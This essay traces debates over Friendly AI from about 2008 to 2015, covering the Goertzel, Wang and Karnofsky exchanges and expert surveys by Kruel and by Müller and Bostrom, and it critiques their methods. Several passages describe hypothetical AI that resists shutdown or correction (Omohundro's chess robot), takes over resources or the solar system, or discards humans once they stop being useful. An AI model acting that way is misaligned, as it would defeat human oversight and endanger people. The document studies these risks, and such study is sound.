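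The best reply in the LessWrong discussion compared AGI with ordinary software. Even accounting programs nearly always have faults in situations nobody has tested, so a self-improving AGI would probably have faults in the part meant to stop it killing everyone. Somebody asked whether the machine could repair its own bugs. It could, but only if it agreed with its makers about what a bug is. The commenter recalled a story in which the creator of an intelligent spaceship says the goal is to reach the stars but sets a course for a planet, and the ship treats the course as a silly error and corrects it.

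Experiments on toddler-level AIs would find many such faults, and Goertzel was right that theory alone would miss most of them. But Yudkowsky's cheesecake machine would pass these experiments, so nobody could say how much they would reduce the risk. This fits Goertzel's own uncertainty better than it fits the slogans about the Holocaust and his grandmother.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director, took up the dispute with Goertzel in January 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel described asking Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, why she thought that an AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. By his account, she first argued from random minds and, when he objected, fell back on "better safe than sorry". He asked the Institute to give up the idea, argue for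 it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said that the view was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument.

This was a large concession, but the claim at issue was stronger than the one the Institute made in its own introduction to the subject. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues forecast no date for advanced AI and did not consider it their job to predict whether things would go well or badly. It takes much less evidence to show that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that somebody should therefore work on the problem, than to show that a particular project will almost certainly kill us.

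### Would a clever machine have a stupid goal?

By March, Goertzel and Muehlhauser were arguing about a superintelligence whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this goal stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean, since they both defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals and the machine would be extremely good at achieving this one.

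Goertzel's argument about computing power was better than his argument about harmony. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so a real intelligent system might run largely on other processes that interact with its environment, and its goals might drift as a result. He thought they would tend to drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous case for this, but added that the Institute had none for the opposite view, even though it paid people to work on such questions full-time.

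In April the discussion moved to Bostrom's paper. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about whether it matters which minds are possible "in principle". Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world different levels of intelligence go with different likely goals. He doubted, for example, that a superintelligence would settle for calculating the digits of pi. A reader replied that many people already spend their lives on pi and happily build supercomputers and invent algorithms to calculate it.

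Goertzel's thesis could well be true without being reassuring. Even if intelligence and goals are correlated in practice, somebody still has to find out which goals go with very high intelligence. Those goals might include curiosity and a wish to be left alone, but no interest in people.

Goertzel also found a gap in how Bostrom worded instrumental convergence. Bostrom wrote that certain means help with a "wide range" of goals, and concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel answered that a wide range doesn't mean nearly all goals, and that the machines people build could fall outside it. If 90% of all possible goals would lead a machine to resist correction, but engineers choose from the other 10%, the 90% figure can't be used to predict how their machines will behave. But the engineers have to know which goals are in that 10%, and choosing them on purpose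 would be a form of friendly design.

Goertzel objected to Omohundro's argument because the drives seemed to depend on evolution, and so would appear only if many separate AIs competed for resources. Muehlhauser replied that he had never thought the argument needed this. Muehlhauser seems to be right, because the chess robot has a reason to stay switched on even if it is the only robot in the world. Goertzel's exception is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's objection, because Hanson expected many AI systems and no single winner, which is close to the situation in which Goertzel agreed that the drives would appear.

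A LessWrong commenter gave another reason to expect good behaviour, arguing that a clever machine would not throw away the benefits of endless cooperation with people. Others supported this with comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips or 50 boxes an hour, and a person can make one of either. The machine gives up two paperclips for each box it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the machine trades one and a half paperclips for the person's box, each ends up half a paperclip better off.

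The principle assumes that the machine's only alternative to trading is to leave the person alone. If the matter and energy that keep the person alive could run a second machine, that machine would make 100 paperclips in the same hour. Several commenters made this point, and one added that the machine might lose more by waiting for a slow human to answer than it gained from the trade. Yudkowsky had described the same limit in 2001, when he argued that cooperation lasts only as long as it is beneficial.

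Goertzel, who had the last word in the dialogue, thought that both sides started from strong intuitions but could defend only weaker versions of them by reason. The Institute felt that AGI would kill everyone, and he felt that OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but each could show only that the outcome was plausible. He observed, however, that a rough intuition is enough to start a project, whereas stopping somebody else's takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. This accurately describes how modern societies work, but it is a poor rule for a project that might endanger people who never agreed to it.

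### Wang on education

Muehlhauser published a similar dialogue in April 2012 with Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system can't foresee everything that will follow from its goals. It derives new goals from old ones as it learns, and the new ones can become independent of the old, as when a child who practises the piano to please her parents ends up playing for its own sake. Designers choose the starting goals, but experience and education shape the later ones, so Wang did not believe that anyone could settle an AGI's safety in advance.

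Bostrom's paper contains a partial answer. He expected an intelligent agent to change its subgoals constantly but protect its final goals, and he thought people's final goals often drift because people don't know exactly what those goals are. He also admitted that people sometimes change their final goals knowingly. Someone who decides to have a child, for example, may not care much about children yet but can predict that they will love their own child for its own sake. If AGI resembles people in this respect, Wang is right that a perfect set of starting goals would guarantee little, but if it resembles Omohundro's chess robot, it may have fixed its goals before anyone starts teaching it.

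Education also works only on a mind that can learn from it. LessWrong readers had already made this point against Goertzel's plan to raise an AGI with care. A keeper can look after a tiger for years and still lose an arm because the tiger is hungry. Parents succeed better with children because children are born with a desire for approval and a capacity for moral feeling. An AGI would need some equivalent, which someone would have to design. So even if Wang is right that design is not enough, it is still necessary.

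### Karnofsky on tools

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted on LessWrong the most detailed criticism the Institute had received from someone deciding whether to recommend it to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he argued that the Institute's version of Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. The Institute planned to work out the right goal and give it to a very powerful machine. If the team had made a mistake in the goal, or in the theory behind it, the machine would act on that mistake with all its power. Karnofsky thought the risk would be unreasonable even if a brilliant team was confident in its own proof.

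Karnofsky suggested that people could build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide. A much more intelligent system might likewise calculate which action would best achieve some purpose and explain the result, without taking the action or wanting anything. People could use such tools to study the safety of more ambitious machines. He thought that the Institute had neglected this possibility, and that its picture of the future depended on too many specific assumptions.

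Yudkowsky replied in June that Google Maps is easy to check because drivers care about little besides the length of the journey. A plan to cure cancer or reform an economy has millions of consequences, and the tool has to select which ones to report. To select well, it needs a good model of what people care about, which is much of the problem that Friendly AI was supposed to solve. He also argued that human approval is not a safeguard if the person doesn't understand the plan.

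The reply shows that a powerful tool would not automatically be safe, but it doesn't show that a tool is no safer than an agent. A person who reads a tool's bad plan has some chance of rejecting it, while an agent acting alone gives nobody that chance. However, a tool's owner can easily turn it into an agent by connecting its recommendations to something that carries them out, and an owner in a hurry would have a reason to do so.

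### Four different kinds of no

These critics could not have signed a shared statement on Canonizer unless it was so vague that Yudkowsky could have signed it too. Goertzel and Karnofsky both accepted that AGI might be catastrophic, but Karnofsky thought the Institute's remedy was not cautious enough, while Goertzel thought it so cautious that it would prevent useful work. Wang wanted people to make AGI safe by teaching it, and Hanson doubted the scenario that made the problem urgent. Several of them might have sided with Yudkowsky in a poll on whether it is important to make AI safe, but all of them would have opposed him in a poll on whether his Institute had the right plan.

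| Name | Claim rejected | Reason | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | One AI could outrun the world before anyone could correct it. | Progress comes from many small improvements, which spread between groups. | A machine that improves its own intelligence may break the pattern of past growth. |
| Ben Goertzel | AGI without provable friendliness would almost certainly end humanity. | Nobody is building a random mind, and nobody has argued rigorously for the claim. | Muehlhauser granted that no clear formal argument was in print. LessWrong readers answered that untested software nearly always has faults. |
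| Pei Wang | Designers can settle an AGI's goals, and so its safety, in advance. | Its goals develop through experience and education. | What a mind learns from its teachers depends on how somebody built it. |
| Holden Karnofsky | The safest course is to build a machine that pursues a Friendly goal. | Any mistake in the goal would be disastrous, and a tool that only advises would be safer. | People cannot check a complicated plan unless the tool already knows what matters to them. |

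## Surveys of specialists, 2009 to 2013

While Goertzel, Wang and Karnofsky argued with the Singularity Institute, others tried to find out what specialists in general thought. They produced one committee report and four surveys. Most of the questions were about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Only Alexander Kruel, in a series of written interviews, asked experts directly about making AI friendly.

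### A committee at Asilomar

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up the subject in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a panel of prominent AI researchers to discuss the long-term future of their field. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safeguards for genetic engineering in 1975, and issued an interim report that August.

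The panel was generally sceptical that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and it suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. But it also wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, so that fewer of them would surprise their makers. In a poll, the panel would have disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether AI was likely to escape human control, but agreed with him that research into safe behaviour was worthwhile.

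This was a committee's judgement, and nobody published a vote. General scepticism could mean that every member had mild doubts, or that most were scornful and a few were frightened. The members also talked to each other before anyone wrote the report, so the report doesn't combine independent opinions. Michie's before-and-after questionnaire at Lake Como could at least have shown whether discussion changed anybody's mind.

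### Two conference surveys

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave a paper survey to participants at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers who wanted to build AGI, and published the results in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). According to Müller and Bostrom, 21 people answered, not anonymously, and the response rate is unknown. Respondents saw a 50% chance that AI would pass a third-grade school exam (the level of a nine-year-old) by 2030, pass the Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

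Respondents also estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four of the 21 put the chance above 60% whoever built it. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, and the others disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

So most respondents thought the outcome depended on who built the machine, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any sufficiently clever machine will be good. However, someone who feared a military AGI may have been worried about generals using an obedient machine rather than about a machine with bad goals of its own, and the question did not distinguish between these fears. With only 21 respondents, one changed answer would also move any percentage by almost five points. Ben Goertzel, who helped run the survey, was a leading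 figure among the people who answered it.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, surveyed its own Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 anonymous answers on paper, a response rate of 41%. They asked participants to assume that no global catastrophe halted progress, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050. Müller and Bostrom described this group as a bit more cautious than the one at AGI-09, though many people belonged to both. As with Klein's poll, the dates are little evidence of whether anyone needs to design the machine's goals.

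### Kruel's interviews

Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, told each expert in a standard email that he was not a journalist, represented no publication and had no formal academic ties. He wanted to estimate how academics saw the risks from AI, and he asked permission to publish their answers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the interviews from 2011 to 2013. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 participants.

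An early version asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI "provably friendly to us and our values" before attempting to build AGI. A note underneath restated this as a question about how much money was currently required to reduce the risks from AI, with the answers "less", "no more", "little more", "much more" and "vastly more".

These are different questions. Shane Legg, who was asked them separately, answered "much more" to the one about money, but added that money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, because few researchers took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes. The scale is also lopsided, with three options for more money and one for less, so someone who picked an answer at random would ask for more 60% of the time.

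Of the ten experts in the table below who were asked the money question, only three used the scale, too few to tell us much about how opinion was distributed. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, said "no more", and Legg said "much more". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, chose "little more" for now, but added in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* that spending should rise to "much" and then "vastly" more as AGI approached.

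Kruel put a more direct version to LessWrong readers in a post called *Survey*. He asked whether friendly AI research "as being conducted by the SIAI" required less support, no more, a little more, much more or vastly more. Of twelve readers who answered his questions, seven wanted more support, including three who chose "vastly more". One said no more was needed, and one thought the research deserved none. The other three didn't know or didn't care.

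One of the seven wanted most of the extra money to go to other researchers, because the subject was too important for one group to monopolise. Respondents couldn't express this view in their answer, because the question asked about the research and the organisation together. Another reader objected to the word "require", which could mean that more support would be nice, that it would be the best use of the next dollar, or that the work was hopeless without it. Someone who thought the Institute did pleasant but minor work could therefore give the same answer as someone who thought it was humanity's only chance.

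Kruel later dropped the phrase "provably friendly" and asked how important it was to research the risks of AI capable of radical self-modification before trying to build it. The table shows how 19 of the 36 experts answered whichever version they received. It omits the other 17, including Pei Wang, Alan Bundy, Michael Littman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, so the totals don't cover the whole series. "Yes" means the expert called the work important or wanted more spent on it, even if they doubted that a proof was possible. "No" means they thought it unimportant or sufficiently funded. "Impossible" means they said only that nobody could do it.

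| Expert | Asked about | Answer in brief | Count | Chance of extinction from badly made AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | Friendliness | Work on it alongside AGI, and spend more as AGI gets closer | Yes | 0.01% this century |
| David Plaisted | Friendliness | Build in some ethical system, and understand the machine well enough to trust it | Yes | No figure |
| Donald Loveland | Friendliness | Important to try, though he thought it could not be done | Yes | 95% eventually |
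| Shane Legg | Friendliness | Much more money, though analysis is shaky until people understand AGI better | Yes | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Laurent Orseau | Friendliness | Quite important, though a proof is doubtful | Yes | Pretty low if people take the risk seriously |
| Richard Loosemore | Friendliness | Absolutely essential, and not difficult | Yes | Rejected the question |
| Kevin Korb | Risk research | The key issue in the ethics of AI | Yes | No figure |
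| Peter Bentley | Friendliness | Machines with any intelligence would be very friendly | No | No figure |
| Brandon Rohrer | Friendliness | No more money | No | Under 1% |
| Tim Finin | Friendliness | No | No | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes | Friendliness | No, because a machine need not have any attitude towards people | No | Zero |
| Eray Ozkural | Friendliness | Not very important if the machine only solves scientific problems | No | No figure |
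| Monica Anderson | Risk research | Not very important | No | 0.00% |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Friendliness | All attempts seem doomed | Impossible | Low "for the next few months" |
| Peter Gacs | Friendliness | An impossible task | Impossible | About 1% |
| Leo Pape | Friendliness | Proof is for mathematics, not for machines | Impossible | No figure |
| Hector Levesque | Friendliness | It is always important to watch for risks, with any technology | Unclear | Low |
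| John Tromp | Risk research | It depends on how much control people give to computers | Unclear | No figure |
| Michael Dyer | Risk research | Robots that could build their own factories would be a serious problem | Unclear | No figure |

That makes seven yes, six no, three impossible and three unclear, but the totals depend on how the answers are classified. Nilsson and Legg wanted more work on safety but did not say it had to come before AGI, so a stricter rule would reduce the yes answers to five. Levesque's remark could count as a mild yes, which would make eight. Counting "impossible" as no would put the sceptics ahead by nine to seven.

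The six who said no gave different reasons. Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, compared a superintelligent machine to an unworldly boffin who answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone. He thought it would have no lust for power unless somebody deliberately gave it one, and as far as he knew nobody was trying to. Anderson thought that any intelligence must be fallible in a complicated world, so people could always unplug it. In her view, ten people armed with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could deal with the latest model. Bentley argued that people have wiped out many species, so a machine would be very stupid to get in their way. This gives a machine a reason to behave well for as long as people are more dangerous than it is.

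Ozkural's "no" is the most misleading, because his position was closer to Karnofsky's than to Hayes's. Like Hayes, he saw no need for friendliness in a program that solves scientific problems on demand, but he was frightened of machines that act on their own. For example, he thought an AI whose goal is to learn as much as possible about the world might take over the solar system to do so. He thought no safety method would control an AI smarter than all of humanity, so he advised against building fully autonomous agents.

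The views of those who said yes varied just as much. Loosemore called friendliness essential but easy, and blamed the Singularity Institute's favourite techniques for making it look hard. He also argued that anyone who designed an AI with unstable motives would fail to make it intelligent enough to be dangerous. If he was right, it is not obvious why work on friendliness was essential, since the dangerous projects would fail anyway.

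Orseau's reason had to do with power. He imagined someone walking in a remote wood, followed for hours by a filthy, insulting stranger. The walker has a box with a button that would make the stranger vanish painlessly, with no witnesses or legal trouble. Orseau suspected that most people would like to say they wouldn't press it but would be highly tempted. An AGI that could copy itself and restore itself from backups might have that kind of power even if it were no more intelligent than a person.

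Schmidhuber, who worked on self-improving AI, believed that somebody could build one friendly machine. But he expected someone to publish a practical recipe for self-improving AI that would work with any goal. Many users would choose goals that conflicted with other people's, and the machines best at multiplying would win. One LessWrong reader was shocked that he didn't conclude that whoever found the recipe should keep it secret.

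Gacs, a computer scientist, thought people were handing over decisions to machines day by day because it often gave them an advantage over competitors. He illustrated this with a Cold War parable. The American and Soviet computers each advise their own side to drop the first bomb on its own military or political headquarters. The Americans have enough common sense to ignore the advice, but the more disciplined Soviets obey and win the war, and from then on machines rule. A perfectly safe design would not help much if the side that used it lost.

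### Extinction figures and the need for design

The last column of the table does not reliably predict the answers on friendliness. Nilsson put the chance of extinction this century at only one in 10,000, but he still wanted more safety work. These views are consistent because, with seven billion people alive at the time, a 0.01% chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of 700,000 lives, which would justify a good deal of research.

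Loveland gave 95% but was much calmer than that figure might imply. He was thinking of artificial life eventually replacing humans, thought people were safe from a takeover this century, and hoped the species would last long enough to evolve into another kind of intelligence or be taken over by one. Dyer considered it certain that humans would lose their dominance, and that they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some around. A respondent's estimate, high or low, therefore doesn't necessarily show how worried he was.

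Some LessWrong readers still found Nilsson's figures hard to reconcile. He gave a 50% chance that by 2050 machines would do 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and a 90% chance that such machines would then become massively superhuman within five years. One reader suggested, as an explanation, that a machine built to do a job such as supplying paperclips would aim to fill the orders, not to maximise the number of paperclips. Wallace had made the same argument in 2007. If Nilsson believed it, he was relying on machines having limited goals, which somebody would have to give them.

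### Who answered Kruel

Kruel said he had no well-defined method for choosing people. He wrote to researchers with many citations, people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", people LessWrong readers suggested, and others those people linked to on their sites. Marvin Minsky, one of the pioneers of AI, was the first person he wrote to and never replied. Without a full list of the people he invited, nobody can work out a response rate.

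Kruel published eleven anonymous replies from experts who had declined to answer or did not want their answers printed. One was a roboticist "and not a futurist". Another called speculation about AI a waste of time until somebody comparable to Newton or Einstein made a breakthrough, and a third thought the idea of a provably friendly system was meaningless. If most of those who stayed silent felt the same way, the named answers overstate experts' interest in Friendly AI. But another of the eleven wouldn't express a firm opinion publicly and said he might say more in private, in a bar. Because Kruel printed names, people with unfashionable fears also had a reason to keep quiet.

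The audience probably made this worse. Readers criticised the answers under each post, and the discussion of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* includes the remark "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot", apparently from one of the experts. In another remark in the same list, the writer said they might not post anything, given the comments.

Readers also criticised the questions. The phrase "human-level intelligence" caused the most trouble, because several experts took it to mean a machine that resembled a person and explained why nobody would build one. Kruel changed it to a machine roughly as good as people "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. At one point the wiki page about the series described it as "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out". Kruel replied on the discussion page, which LessWrong preserves, that he had twice asked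 the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times. The changes improved the questions, but they also mean that the 36 people did not all answer the same ones.

### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom ran a more systematic survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They could reach the association's members only through a mailing list, but they sent everyone else a personal link and up to two reminders.

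The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. Assuming it would exist at some point, they then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years. In the last question, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, described on the form as "existential catastrophe".

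The date and thirty-year columns below give medians, and the outcome columns give means. "Good" combines the two favourable outcomes.

| Group | Replies | Year for a 50% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
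| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The survey became known for the claim that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome. Müller and Bostrom got this figure by averaging the probabilities that all respondents gave to each outcome, then adding the averages for "bad" (13%) and "extremely bad" (18%) to make 31%. Because the figure is built from averages, it does not mean that a third of the experts expected things to go badly. If seven out of ten people gave a bad outcome a 10% chance and the other three gave it 80%, the average would also be 31%, even though most of them thought a bad outcome unlikely.

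The figure also depends on how much weight each group gets. The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the replies, because its members were more likely to answer. The estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome would be about 28% if the four groups counted equally, and about 25% if each counted in proportion to the number of people invited. Some people belonged to more than one group, and the survey counted their reply once for each, so fewer than 170 people answered.

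By the same method, the chance of a good outcome was 52%, so the experts thought advanced AI more likely to turn out well than badly. Müller and Bostrom emphasized the risk instead, concluding that superintelligence was "quite possibly bad for humanity" and that people should study it before it was too late. The last question, however, asked about the effect of machines that can do most human jobs and did not mention superintelligence, although respondents had considered it in the previous question.

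The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The researchers avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" in their questions because people associated them with particular groups. But their letter to the most-cited authors said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Only the worst outcome on the form came with an explanation of how extreme it was. Nobody tested whether a neutral letter or a similar explanation of "extremely good" would have changed the answers.

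### AGI researchers and the most-cited authors

The AGI researchers gave an existential catastrophe a 24% chance on average, three times the figure from the most-cited authors. The two groups expected the machines at similar times, so timing probably doesn't explain the AGI researchers' greater worry. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors. For a 90% chance, the medians were 2065 and 2070.

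The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The AGI group's median chance of superintelligence within two years was 15%, against 5% for the most-cited authors, and its median chance within thirty years was 90%, against 50%. The AGI group also gave "extremely good" a higher chance, 28% against 20%. It put 52% on the two extreme outcomes combined, while the most-cited authors put 28% on them and favoured "on balance good". This fits the arguments of the previous years. People who expect machines to go far beyond humans tend to expect either wonderful or terrible results, while others see AI as another useful technology with some drawbacks.

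But the 29 of the 100 most-cited authors who replied may not be typical of the whole group. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and thought that even compiling such questions was a waste of time. If others ignored the invitation for the same reasons, the survey missed many of the people most likely to dismiss the subject. The 29 gave bad or extremely bad outcomes a 21% chance on average. The average for all 100 could be anywhere from 6% to 77%, depending on what the other 71 thought.

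Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether people who hadn't replied held different views from those who had. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average, and the one from Thessaloniki gave dates earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. The researchers found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected it later, but acknowledged that the sample was very small. The published check also compared only the dates people expected, not the outcomes. Dreyfus objected to the whole exercise, so people who shared his objection were the least likely to answer even when pressed.

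The survey had no question about whether AI must be designed to be friendly. As with Michie's question about takeover, people who disagreed about this could have given the same answer.

### Whose opinion counts

The difference between 24% and 8% matters only to someone who trusts one group more than the other. Advocates of Friendly AI argued that AI researchers knew a lot about current methods, particularly in their own specialities, but had rarely studied the long-term effects of AI. Several of Kruel's experts said similar things about themselves. One anonymous expert said the subject was outside his primary expertise, and another said he should know more about it than he did. A reader commenting on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* complained that of the four researchers interviewed, only Nilsson seemed familiar with Omohundro's argument about a machine's basic drives. Nilsson had recommended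 one of Omohundro's articles.

Hayes's answers illustrate the problem. His question-answering boffin has no ambition, but Omohundro's chess robot has none either and would still resist being switched off. Hayes may have had a good reply, but he did not give one. He also raised an objection that people who had studied the danger would need to answer. He said that nobody had demonstrated self-modification in any useful sense, and that a learning system becomes better informed without becoming more intelligent. Researchers who think the machine in an argument could not exist have little reason to work through the rest of the argument.

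The people who had studied the question were open to a different criticism, that they had chosen the subject because they already believed AI was dangerous. People on LessWrong compared them to philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God but already did before they learned the arguments. This kind of selection can produce a worried majority among specialists even if studying the subject changes nobody's mind. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 AI researchers think AI is very dangerous. If half of those 50 and only 2% of the other 950 specialise in its risks, there will be 25 worried specialists and 19 unworried ones. A survey of the specialists would find that 57% were worried, compared with 5% of the whole field.

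Legg is an example of someone whose belief came early. In his 2011 interview he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and he later told TIME that he had made that prediction more than two decades before. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and was building it at DeepMind. Because he held his view early, his long experience in the field doesn't explain it, though his reasons may still have been good.

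Selection affects ordinary AI researchers as well. People convinced that AI will kill everyone have a reason not to spend their careers improving it, and Yudkowsky gave up his plans to write AI code for roughly that reason. Researchers who remain also have jobs and funding to protect. AGI researchers have a further motive to expect early success, as one LessWrong commenter noted after talking to some of them. They seemed to reason that their own approach had a good chance, and that if they couldn't do it, nobody could.

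The Thessaloniki group's answers are some evidence that worry about superintelligence is not limited to people who believe it is near. Müller and Bostrom described the group's members as mostly theoretical and often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. They gave bad or extremely bad outcomes a 35% chance, almost the same as the AGI group's 36%, although they assigned less of it to catastrophe. Both groups were used to thinking about AI in general and had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The AGI group had also received the questionnaire about ten days after meetings that included one on the impacts and risks of AGI.

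Müller and Bostrom instead attributed the pattern to a difference between the theoretical and technical groups. This doesn't fit their own report that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. A better test, which none of these surveys ran, would be to survey AI researchers before and after they read the best arguments on both sides. If reading made them more worried, the specialists' greater worry would be less likely to come from selection alone.

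Nobody in any of the groups had a forecasting record on this subject, so the groups could not be compared on that basis. The survey did ask which kinds of research might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. About 40% of all respondents chose artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets, the combination behind today's language models, while 48% chose cognitive science. The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer. Among the AGI researchers, 46% chose it, while none of the most-cited authors did. So far the most-cited authors look right about that, but this doesn't make them authorities on what goals a machine will have.

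The claims behind Friendly AI call for different kinds of knowledge. AI researchers are probably the best people to ask whether machines could do most human jobs and how well engineers can control what a system learns. But they have no special training in whether a superintelligence would keep cooperating with people it no longer needed. Someone who has spent years studying the arguments may have better judgment on that question, whatever their reason for studying them. Answering a single question about whether the outcome will be good or bad requires both kinds of knowledge, and very few respondents in these surveys could claim both.

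## The question reaches mainstream AI research, 2014 to 2017

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and within months the dispute had moved from LessWrong to the newspapers. That December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The book had prompted this attention, along with recent comments by the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

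The argument was familiar to anyone who had read Bostrom's earlier papers, and he did not claim that superintelligence was near. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded, judged in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject little attention until that year.

### Russell's version of the problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, was harder for AI researchers to ignore than a philosopher. In November 2014 he replied to Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the fear of AI to religious superstition. Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap drones that fly around killing people. He argued that the drones do the harm whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sends them out, so society should find a way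 to control drones and stop worrying about algorithms.

Russell worried that a machine would make good decisions in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal, and he set aside "spooky emergent consciousness". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces his argument, which has two premises. The first is that the machine's goal may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. The second, which comes from Omohundro, is that any sufficiently capable system will try to survive and acquire resources.

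Russell also gave a mathematical reason why, in his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If a system can set several quantities but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

An invented example shows why. A machine divides £100 a day between making bottles and cleaning the factory's waste water. Each pound spent on production makes one bottle, and the objective counts only bottles, so the machine spends nothing on cleaning. Adding clean water to the objective doesn't necessarily help. If the designer makes a pound of cleaning count for as much as two bottles, the machine will spend all £100 on cleaning and make no bottles. The designer has to include everything that matters and also get the trade-off right.

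Lanier's remedy would help against drones, whoever sends them. But people can restrict only the equipment they have thought of, and a machine like the one Russell describes would look for means they had left unrestricted.

Wiener had made much the same argument in 1960, as Russell later acknowledged. It doesn't depend on a hard takeoff or on a particular date for advanced AI. It mainly supports the second of the five claims in "AI must be designed to be friendly", that a machine's goals will not be good by default. Researchers could accept the argument and still expect to correct mistakes as they appeared, or see no reason to start work yet.

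### "Alignment" replaces "Friendly AI"

According to *ai alignment*, a reference page on LessWrong, Russell coined "value alignment problem" for the task of matching an AI's preferences to human ones. Yudkowsky and MIRI took up "alignment" from about 2015, and the word is meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, the way you would point a rocket. Readers associated "Friendly AI" with Yudkowsky's proposals, but researchers could work on alignment without having an opinion on those proposals.

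In 2015 many prominent machine learning researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The letter recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. The institute invited proposals on topics ranging from keeping control of an AI system to liability law and the labour market, so a researcher who cared only about who pays when a driverless car crashes could sincerely sign the letter.

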